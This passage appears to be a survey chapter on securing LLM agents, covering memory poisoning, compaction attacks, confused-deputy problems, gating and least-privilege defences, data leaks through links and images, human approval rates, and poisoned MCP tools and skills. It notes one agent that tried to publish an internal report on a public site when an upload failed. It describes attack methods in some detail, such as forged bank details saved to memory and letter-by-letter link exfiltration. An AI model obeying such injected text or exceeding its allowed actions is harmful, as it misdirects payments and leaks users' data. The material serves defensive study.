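Deleting a seller's claim about a rival protects only one decision. Many agents save what they read and reuse it later, so a false statement that does no harm today can cause a wrong payment next month. By then the agent may have no record that a stranger wrote it.

### From an email to a payment

Agents keep information mainly in the conversation history, summaries of that history, and long-term memory. The conversation history holds everything from the current session, with emails and tool results still marked as such. When the history approaches the limit of what the model can read, the host software has a model summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Long-term memory persists across sessions, usually as short notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026)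 divides these notes into facts, records of past tasks, and procedures for repeating a task.

They also identify four ways for text to get into long-term memory, only the first of which needs an injected command. An agent may obey a command to save something, follow the operator's standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, write a compaction summary to memory, or save a finished task as a reusable procedure.

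Suppose that in March an impostor emails the firm to say that a supplier has changed banks. The user asks the office assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and the assistant, which has instructions to remember useful facts, saves the supplier's supposed new account number. In April the real supplier sends an invoice asking for payment to its usual account. The user tells the assistant to pay, and the assistant uses the number in its notes and pays the impostor.

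The April email is genuine, so it passes every check. Nobody has altered the note since March, but the note lacks input integrity because the agent treats a stranger's claim as its own knowledge.

### Content that loses its source

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this failure authority collapse. Let *p* be a claim and *H* the history it came from. The correct label for the claim, *ℓ\**(*p*, *H*), permits a set of uses, Π(*ℓ\**(*p*, *H*)). Once the agent has rewritten the claim as a note *m*, the note appears to permit a set of uses Π̂(*m*). A false upgrade occurs when

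Π̂(*m*) ⊈ Π(*ℓ\**(*p*, *H*)),

which means that the note appears to permit something its source didn't. Authority collapse is the loss, during rewriting, of the information about the source that would have prevented this. The claim can be true. A user's own statement and an unconfirmed report can both become the same note about where the user lives, although only the user's statement justifies changing their profile.

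Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair, the user states the claim, and in the other it comes only from a source that can't authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. They tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from widely used systems. False upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and in the remaining one the model saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models saved 26.0% of the unauthorised claims, and about two-thirds of the saved claims lost the limits their source imposed.

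When the researchers made models keep the claim, 55.8% of cases ended in a false upgrade. Telling the models to also record the speaker and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%.

### How often an attack reaches memory and works later

Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, on 3,240 attacks. In each test, the agent read the attacker's text in one session, and the user asked about a related subject in another. Both agents ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120b.

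| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reached memory | 34.3% | 66.7% |
| Of those, attacks that affected the later session | 17.4% | 64.7% |
| Plausible false facts that reached memory | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| Of those, false facts that affected the later session | 5.9% | 42.1% |

Combining the two stages for each type of attack gives an average success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely and puts its memory into the operator's instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for a note before it can use it. The false bank detail is an example of the attacks in the last two rows. Detectors often miss these attacks because the text looks like ordinary information. PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks with obvious signals, such as a command to save something, but only 43% of the others.

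Attackers can also exploit compaction by repeating a claim, since the summarising model tends to treat repeated claims as important. This put the claim into memory in 45% of attempts on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes. Other memory designs are vulnerable too. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five systems on 155 multi-session tasks and found all five susceptible, though the later effects varied widely.

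Opinions can persist in the same way as facts. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) wrote 7,000 slanted social media comments about brands, celebrity rumours, policies and politicians, and had an OpenClaw agent summarise feeds containing them. With six smaller models, the agent's later answers matched the planted opinion 97.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.9% without an attack. With GPT-5.5, they matched it 91.0% of the time, compared with 41.8% without an attack.

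The attack also required the user to install the attacker's add-on for summarising feeds. The add-on recognised the planted comments by a hidden statistical pattern in their wording and saved them in a form that the agent would consult later. When the researchers retested one model without those two features of the add-on, it matched the planted opinion only 3% to 22% of the time. In three of the four categories, that was less often than with no attack.

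The agents adopted the opinions even though the saved notes identified them as comments seen in a feed. A separate model that checked each note as the agent saved it caught 82.1% of the planted notes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of ordinary ones.

### Ranking memories by source

If an agent can't keep false notes out of its memory, it can still prefer notes from better sources. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured how useful a memory remains while it contains false statements. He tested Aegis, a system from his own company, on 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short, ordinary-looking exchanges that gave a wrong answer. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the stored notes and reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. Aegis's screening blocked none of them, though it caught 83% of indirect injections in a separate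 test.

Aegis also scores each note by how closely it matches the question and how far the system trusts its source:

score = *wₛ* × similarity + *wₜ* × trust + other terms.

Trust is 0 for an untrusted source and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. Other things being equal, an untrusted note therefore outranks one from the user's conversations if its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7*wₜ*/*wₛ*, where *wₜ* and *wₛ* are the weights on trust and similarity. The default weights of 0.15 and 0.60 give a threshold of 0.175. The false notes reused the wording of the questions and gained 0.32 in similarity, so the ranking did almost nothing to stop them. Karunanidhi then raised the threshold to 0.544 by changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45.

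| Accuracy | Source ignored | Default weights | Stronger weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False notes added | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| No false notes, but the true answers came from untrusted sources | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

In the second row, the stronger weights kept every note containing a true answer out of the results. The agent usually said it didn't know, so the memory was useless. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of results that can come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested this. Such a limit could still let through a note with a forged account number.

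### Summaries in the user's place

Some defences decide what an agent may do by reading the user's latest message. Progent, for example, uses a model to turn the request into a list of permitted tool calls. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that when an agent's context is compacted into a summary, other people's text can end up in what these defences treat as the user's message. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message.

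In one test, the user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which an attacker wrote, lists a different account as plain data. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. When Progent wrote its policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). Using a stronger model to write the policies reduced this to 59%. When Progent wrote its policy from the user's own messages, the policy never allowed the payment. The test used a new policy for each request because Progent's usual single policy per session let the agent complete only 12% of second tasks, compared with 68% when each request had its own policy.

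The summarising models were good at spotting commands. In a related test, when the attacker's account had arrived in an injected instruction, two recent models flagged it in 219 of the 220 summaries that included it. They rarely flagged an account presented as data.

Fei and colleagues prove that this weakness has no purely textual cure. Let *p_L* be the chance that a system accepts a value from a genuine record, and *p_A* the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. If the system sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it, then

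*p_L* − *p_A* ≤ *d*,

where *d* measures how different genuine and forged records look, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If the forgeries look exactly like genuine notices, a system that accepts 90% of the genuine ones must also accept 90% of the forgeries.

Their remedy is to have Progent write its policy only from the user's original messages, while the agent reads the summary. The host software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the message word for word through compaction. Before Progent writes a policy, the software checks that the tagged messages are authentic, complete and in order. If a check fails, the policy permits nothing.

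Across 40 attacked tasks, seven attacks succeeded when Progent read the summary. With the remedy, none succeeded, though the agent itself still worked from the summary. The remedy protects only what the user has stated. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account a document gives, the limit on telling forged records from genuine ones still applies.

### Limiting what a stored claim can authorise

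For notes that last across sessions, the software can store a trust label outside the text, where the model can't rewrite it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe a system that does this in three steps:

1. When the agent saves a note, the software records which channel each claim came from, or the least trusted channel if there were several.
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software finds the notes that supplied its arguments. If the match is ambiguous, the least trusted candidate counts.
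3. The software compares that label with the risk of the action. Text from outside is enough for looking something up, but a payment needs the user's recorded confirmation.

The false account number would keep its "external" label from March to April, and the payment would not go through until the user confirmed the account. Writing the source into the note without the third step did little to prevent attacks, which still succeeded 97% and 100% of the time in made-up scenarios with notes from two small models.

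The labels have to be right. With a fifth of the source labels missing, the full system still blocked every attack, but only 81% of legitimate actions succeeded. With 10% of the confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies three ways an untrusted claim can gain authority it shouldn't have. The agent can paraphrase the claim into its own note, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. In Louck's design, anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received such text. The agent can make a payment based on an untrusted value only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value, such as the firm's register and the bank, or if the user approves that exact payment.

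Across eight models, these three methods succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended agent and never against Louck's design. The design also allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmation. A model-checking program found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states of a small version with three notes and two sessions. Louck extends this result to larger memories partly through an argument made by hand. The design's protection also depends on the software labelling each channel correctly.

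### Quarantine and rollback

A stricter agent could quarantine notes from untrusted sources until someone has checked them. Dash and colleagues recommend this as one option but didn't test it. Quarantine would have kept the false account number out of April's payment, but someone would have to review every useful fact that arrives by email.

Rollback can remove bad notes after someone discovers them, but it can't recover the payment. Karunanidhi recorded each false note's identifier when adding it, and could later restore the memory to its exact earlier state. A firm that discovers the forged email in May has a harder job because it must also find every summary and procedure that drew on the email. Some agents revise their procedures after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as sound, so a bad step can spread into later versions. Without records of each entry's sources,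 the firm would have to erase everything stored since March or accept that some of the damage remains.

### Forgetting or staying contaminated

Raghavan and Schneier argue that an agent has no good way to recover from a poisoned history. Clearing the history loses all the context, keeping it leaves the contamination in place, and summarizing it carries the injection into the summary.

Summaries often leave out the attacker's details. Of 1,472 summaries that Fei and colleagues examined, 918 omitted the attacker's account number or address, but the omission didn't always help. In the simulated bank, 78 of 410 policies based on such summaries still allowed the attacker's transfer, usually because they left the recipient unspecified. When the researchers ran agents under policies of this kind, 26 of 80 completed the attacker's action after reading the poisoned item again. Omitting the attack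 from memory is therefore a weaker remedy than Raghavan and Schneier's dilemma implies, because the forged email is still in the mailbox and the agent can read it again.

Memory that preserves provenance is a third option for actions. The agent keeps the note, but the software stops the note from authorising a payment by itself. In the end-to-end test by Zhan and colleagues, storing provenance labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed at about 40%. This requires an extra confirmation whenever a legitimate value comes only from an untrusted source.

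It is much less of an option for what the agent treats as true and tells people. Louck's system lets untrusted notes influence answers by design, and the social media experiment suggests that naming the source may not stop a model from adopting the claim. If the user asks which account the supplier uses, the agent may give the impostor's number. If the user then types that number into a payment request, the number counts as the user's own instruction. Louck's software shows the source alongside such an answer, so the user may notice that the number came from an email.

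## Output integrity: what gives an action its authority

Output integrity depends on who had the authority to order each part of an action. For example, a payment to an impostor can look normal because the call uses a real tool, the account number has the right number of digits, and the firm pays this supplier every month. But if the account number came from a forged email, nobody entitled to decide where the firm's money goes chose that account.

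### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler could write a debugging report to any file the user named. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user told the compiler to write the report to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing file.

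The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. It had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and couldn't indicate which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Checking for suspicious file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because some users had good reasons to write to that directory and the list of sensitive files could grow.

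Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user without access to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for it.

An agent that pays invoices is also a deputy. It has the firm's authority to pay, but it takes the account number from someone without that authority. Under Hardy's remedy, the payment tool would accept only a reference to a payee already in the firm's register, so an account number in an email would be useless by itself.

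Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. They define a program as free of such attacks if, for every resource the attacker wants to change, the attacker either can't affect what the program writes there or could have written the same thing directly. In one counterexample, the program writes to the right place but copies a value the attacker supplied. In another, the attacker's data determines which of two values the program writes. A supplier could exploit an agent in the first way by inflating the amount on an invoice, and in the second by making a false claim that determines whether the agent pays. In the paper's model, tracking everything that influenced each value prevents all such attacks except those that pass through a deliberate endorsement.

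### Three kinds of authority for one payment

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that puts a gate between the agent and its tools. The model may propose any call, and the gate runs it only if there is authority for the call's fields, its effect and the decision to make it. The paper's examples come from coding agents, but the design also works for the invoice.

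Someone first writes a policy that classifies every field of the payment tool. Protected fields are those that select, authorise or shape the action. A policy for the payment might look like this:

| Part of the payment | Source of authority | What the supplier's email may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | The user's request | Nothing |
| Account number | The supplier register | A number for trusted code to check against the register |
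| Amount | The order | A total for trusted code to compare with the order |
| Approval status | The firm's approval records | Nothing, even if the email contains the word "approved" |
| Payment reference | None needed, if the bank treats it as plain text | The text itself |
| Paying now, and only once | A single-use permission | The result of comparing the totals |

When the agent proposes a payment, the gate takes five steps:

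1. It puts the call into a standard form, called a manifest, that also records the policy version and the current state of the firm's records.
2. It checks what influenced each protected field.
3. It checks the effect of any content that the tool will interpret.
4. It uses up a single-use permission that matches this manifest.
5. It runs the call. If anything has changed since the checks, the manifest no longer matches and the gate rejects the call.

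A value from the email can enter a protected field only through what Santos-Grueiro calls a typed release. A small trusted program puts the account number into standard form, looks it up in the register and, if it belongs to the supplier, releases it to the account field of this payment. This endorsement is limited to one field, so it gives the email no influence over the amount or the choice of tool. The payment reference needs no release because it has no authority. If another agent later reads the reference on a bank statement, that agent has to treat it as untrusted text.

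An action's effect needs separate authority because some content triggers actions when a tool reads it. Suppose the assistant makes payments by uploading a payment file to the bank. The destination and file name could both be correct while the file contains an extra payment. The gate therefore has to determine which payments the bank would make and authorise exactly those. For a coding agent, the gate authorises the exact change to the repository instead of the text of the patch, because the same patch could have a different effect on another version of the code.

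Correct fields and a correct effect don't establish whether the agent should pay, or how many times. If an email falsely claims that the first transfer failed, a second payment would have the same account, amount and reference as the first. The gate stops the second payment because the first used up the permission.

CXI counts every influence on a field, not just the source of its characters. If a sentence in the email makes the agent choose the payment tool, the choice counts as untrusted even though the tool's name came from the operator. Once a model has read the email, the email could influence every field the model writes, so CXI has the model write protected fields without access to the email. With an open model, the software can block access to the email's tokens or rerun the model on trusted text alone. With a commercial model, one call reads the email and proposes values, and a separate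 call that receives only trusted text and released values fills in each field.

### What the gate let through

Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting through the gate in 400 episodes with coding agents. The agents completed the task safely in 231 episodes. In another 73, the software couldn't parse the model's output. In 61 it found no authorisation for the effect, and in 35 it ran an authorised action that didn't complete the task. Actions therefore ran in only 266 episodes. On AgentDojo, agents safely completed 199 of 720 episodes across six test conditions.

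The absence of escapes mainly shows that the gate works as designed, because an escape means that the gate ran something its own policy forbids. If the trusted code released any account number with the right number of digits, the firm would pay the forger and this would not count as an escape. Writing good policies is hard even for the system's designer. An audit of the policies for 24 tools and other output channels initially found 18 problems, nine of them serious, including approvals granted through ordinary text. Santos-Grueiro corrected these, but another company would have to write and check policies for its own tools.

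Other tests better show why the gate is needed. In one set of attacks, open models proposed an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases. Including the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67. In a further 192 cases, checking only the format of calls let every unauthorised call run. Simpler versions of the gate also missed attacks. Of 20 test attacks, a version that approximately tracked where arguments came from stopped 12, and one with field-by-field permissions but no record of calls stopped 10. The full system stopped all 20, though these attacks were designed to exercise its different parts.

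CXI protects only actions that pass through the gate, and assumes that the host software and tools are trustworthy. It doesn't check whether an authorised patch is good, or whether text that the agent copies into a report will mislead its readers.

### Least privilege with Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For example, a rule might allow a payment only to a particular account and only up to £1,050. Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted.

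The agent may later need other permissions, so the model can propose a new policy after a tool returns a result. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P′* is the proposed policy, a logic solver checks whether

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If the new policy allows nothing beyond what the current one allows, the software applies it automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an injection manipulates the model that writes the policies.

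Narrowing a policy may not be safe in the invoice case, although Shi and colleagues consider it safe. If the user doesn't specify an account, the initial policy might allow payment to any account. After the agent reads a forged invoice, the model could narrow the policy to the account listed there, and the software would apply the change without requiring approval. The agent could then pay only the thief's account. Progent checks the account number against a rule but, unlike CXI, doesn't track where the number came from. It also checks each call separately, so it would allow a second identical payment unless the policy had changed.

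Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. The first policy without updates reduced it to 2.5%. In the main test, an automatic approver accepted every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user. The guarantee about approval therefore did not contribute to the 1.0% figure, which depended on the model writing sensible policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause the update step to loosen a policy, and that handwritten policies are prone to errors.

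Most tests of defences that work outside the model use fixed attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) tested Progent with an attack designed to exploit it. The attack presented an unwanted action as a routine part of the task so that the policy-writing model would allow it. Averaged over three areas of AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. No attack succeeded on the office tasks, even without a defence. Averaged over the other two areas, fixed attacks succeeded about 39% of the time without Progent and 6% with it, and the adaptive attack about 4%.

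This result is better than those of the detectors and specially trained models against adaptive attackers, but it is weak evidence that Progent would withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues used a small model, eight user tasks in each area and one handwritten attack, whose disguise may also have made the agent less likely to obey it. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. Agents with Progent completed 27% of tasks under attack, compared with 45% without it, and made about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions, such as supplying a false account number for a payment the user wants.

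### Limiting what an agent can combine

A simpler approach is to avoid building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025) warns against this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to find the private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this, and Willison thinks external communication is usually the easiest to remove.

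Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, covers more than data theft. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following in one session: untrusted inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check.

Both rules are easy to apply when designing a product, but an agent that follows them can still cause harm. An agent that reads the web and posts public comments has no private data, yet an injection can still make it post something libelous. An agent that compares invoices with confidential orders and reports only to its user can't send anything out, but a supplier's false claim may persuade it to give the wrong advice. Memory can also defeat a per-session limit, because a forged account number saved in one session can reach a later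 one that reads no new untrusted content.

An agent can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt.

Conversely, an agent can have all three abilities and still be reasonably safe. For example, a fixed plan might let it read a private calendar and a stranger's email, then send only "yes" or "no" to an address the user typed. An injection could change the answer but couldn't send the calendar. The invoice assistant also needs all three, so the Rule of Two would require supervision or a check such as CXI's.

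### Leaks through links and images

An agent can send data out without calling a tool. If its reply contains an image stored on an outside server, the user's software contacts that server to display the image. An injection can make the agent put private data in the image's address, and the attacker then reads the data in the server's records. A link can leak data the same way if the user clicks on it or the software fetches a preview. A policy that covers only tool calls doesn't prevent these leaks, because the agent only writes text.

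Willison has collected many examples. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and images in those emails could leak links for downloading the user's files. Salesforce limited the sites from which its agent could load images, but the list included an expired domain. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data from the agent.

A list of allowed sites can also fail when the site is legitimate. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's servers, so researchers had it upload a user's files to an attacker's account there. A rule about destinations has to cover who receives the data, not just which company runs the server.

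An agent can leak information through its choice of links. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used links on fetched pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Paul's site offered a link for each letter and had the agent spell out these details by following the links. Each choice among 26 links can reveal up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

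OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Willison welcomed it, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from extracting data. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop a prompt injection from making an answer wrong.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

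Many designs rely on a person to authorise whatever the software can't. How much protection this gives depends on exactly what the person approves. Dongol shows this with two versions of an email assistant that has private data in its memory. In both, Alice approves a reply before the assistant sends it.

In the first version, Alice's approval lets the assistant use the mail tool once, with any message. An injected command can make the assistant send the private data after Alice approves her reply but before the assistant sends that reply. This uses up the approval, so the software blocks Alice's reply.

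In the second version, Alice approves the exact message, so an injected call gets through only if it would send that same message. A small leak remains if the private data is identical to the reply. The injected call then sends the reply one step early, and an attacker who can measure the timing learns that the two match. The assistant is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but not against one who can also time them.

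If the user gives the agent permission to "use the payment tool" for the invoice, an injection could choose the account. Approving £1,050 to one specific account prevents an injection from changing the payment later. However, if the approval screen only repeats the account number from a forged invoice, the user may approve the theft. The software could also show that the account number came from an email and differs from the one in the supplier register.

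### Whether models ask and people check

If the model decides when to request approval, it may fail to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models, a score of 0.98 out of 1 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general. A year earlier, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported 100% for financial transactions and 91% overall, although OpenAI considered the overall figure an underestimate. A score of 0.98 could still mean that one payment in 50 goes ahead without confirmation. Software that holds every payment until someone approves it avoids this problem.

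People review permission requests much less reliably than models make them. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers used its coding agent, Claude Code. During each session, the researchers replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

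Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six of the 116 that it allowed, so adding a human check after it would have helped little. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default.

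In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But the attackers had optimised their text against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how auto mode would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection.

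The way an agent asks for approval also seems to affect how carefully people review its requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such reviews require the attention that most testers failed to give, so they are more likely to work if agents rarely ask for them.

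## Tools, skills and models that may themselves be compromised

Many agents use tools written by strangers, and every large model has learned from strangers' text. CaMeL, CXI and most other defences nevertheless assume that tools carry out their calls correctly, that tool descriptions are honest, and that nobody has tampered with the model. For example, a user who approves a payment of £1,050 to the right account still relies on the payment tool to send that sum to that account.

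### How a tool's description reaches the model

A model has to read a tool's description before it can call the tool. Models usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

The tool's maker runs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Under the protocol's specification, the host software requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of arguments. The host software puts these in the model's context, and the model reads them to choose a tool.

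Whoever writes a tool's description can put text in front of the model at the start of every task. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this danger with a tool for adding two numbers. Its description contained instructions to read a private key from the user's computer and pass the contents as an extra argument. Researchers call this tool poisoning. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) cites an early study that found it in 5.5% of MCP servers.

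A hostile tool description can mislead an agent even if the agent never calls the tool. For example, a currency converter's description might state that all supplier payments now go through a new clearing account, and the model would read this next to the description of the genuine payment tool. A fixed plan doesn't prevent this, because the planner has to read the tool descriptions to write the plan, even though it never sees an email.

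### Changes after approval

An MCP server can change its list of tools at any time, and should notify the host software when it does. It can also return different tools to callers with different credentials, so a security reviewer may not see the tools a customer gets. An attacker can publish a harmless tool, wait for people to approve it, and then alter it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) lists this "rug pull" among the known attacks on MCP.

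The host software can store a hash of each tool's description when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the hash changes. This detects changes to the description but not to the tool's code, because the code may run on the maker's server.

A server can also attach hints to a tool, such as a mark that it only reads data, and some host software then skips the confirmation step. But a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as the protocol's maintainers point out on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. They advise developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox, but acknowledge that most host software treats installation as the sign of trust. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification describes tools as "arbitrary code execution" and requires the user's consent before any call. This protection depends on the user's attention,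 and most of the testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests approved a dangerous command.

### Skills and the ClawHavoc campaign

A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, often with scripts. At the start of a session, the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. When a skill looks relevant, the agent loads the full instructions and may run the scripts with its own permissions. Liu and colleagues describe a "consent gap": once a user approves a skill, the skill can read files, download code and contact servers without asking again.

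Anyone can publish a skill. One directory, skills.sh, listed more than 1.3 million in October 2026, according to Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*

In early 2026 the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. It judged 341 malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by another company, Antiy, describes how the attackers registered as developers and uploaded skills in bulk, disguised as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and similar tools. In the documentation, the attackers told users to first install another program, which was malware. The Mac version stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners couldn't open.

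By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Antiy counted 1,184. Both are counts of uploads, many of them near-copies of one another. Koi, which sells protection against such software, does not report how many victims there were.

### What the audits counted

The most widely quoted audit is by Liu and colleagues, who collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces in December 2025. After removing duplicates, very short files and other unusable entries, they analysed 31,132. Their software found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of these, or 26.1%. The percentage applies only to the 31,132 skills analysed, although Qu and colleagues quote it alongside the total of 42,447.

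"Vulnerability" here covers both malice, such as stealing credentials, and carelessness, such as installing another package without specifying the version. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the software's alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Liu and colleagues estimate that between 23% and 30% of skills are actually vulnerable. In 5.2% of skills, they found patterns that they consider strong signs of malicious intent, but these patterns include downloading and running a script from the internet, which ordinary installers also do.

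*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that scanners flag far more skills than are malicious. ClawHub's own scanner had marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. The researchers checked 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and the GitHub project containing it, to see whether the skill's behaviour made sense as part of the project. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This check would miss an attacker who builds a convincing project around a malicious skill, so 0.52% is probably too low, but the 26.1% figure is certainly not the chance that a newly installed skill is malware.

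The same study found that a safe skill can become dangerous if a stranger takes over the GitHub project where it is stored. Some marketplaces link to skills on GitHub instead of hosting them, and seven abandoned projects there were open to takeover. This affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

### Bad instructions among good ones

Defences that teach a model to ignore instructions in data don't work for skills, because a skill consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. The model instead has to distinguish good instructions from bad ones within a skill.

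In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) added hostile lines to 23 useful skills. They paired these injections with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases, which they ran on coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly with models from late 2025. In 76 cases the injected instruction was plainly harmful, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. In the other 126 it could be legitimate in some settings. For example, a line added to a skill for editing presentations told the agent to back up every file to an outside server.

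Success rates for the plainly harmful instructions ranged from 8.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Rates for the ambiguous instructions ranged from 41% to 79%. The second range is harder to interpret, because an agent with no information about the firm's rules can't know whether the backup server is approved.

The researchers therefore also gave the agents a written policy. Averaged over three models, agents carried out the ambiguous instructions 46.8% of the time with no policy and 26.1% of the time when a policy forbade the action. When a policy explicitly authorised the action, the rate was 43.1%, slightly lower than with no policy.

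Hiding the harmful part of ambiguous attacks in a script raised their success rate from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the model ran the script without reading it. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but the attacks were simple and were not optimised for any model, so a determined attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

### Why inspection and sandboxes fall short

Tool integrity requires a component to do only what it declares. A payment plug-in, for example, must not read unrelated files, contact undeclared servers, change data outside its documented scope or run extra commands.

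One defense is to inspect code before installing it. Guo and colleagues tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills. The strongest detector made for skills caught 98.4% of those with malicious code, but did far worse on those with malicious written instructions. Malicious code can also evade detection. Koi found two skills in which a working search function also opened a back door, so ordinary use of the skill triggered it. Liu and colleagues' scanner missed code that assembled a web address from fragments and code that ran only under certain conditions.

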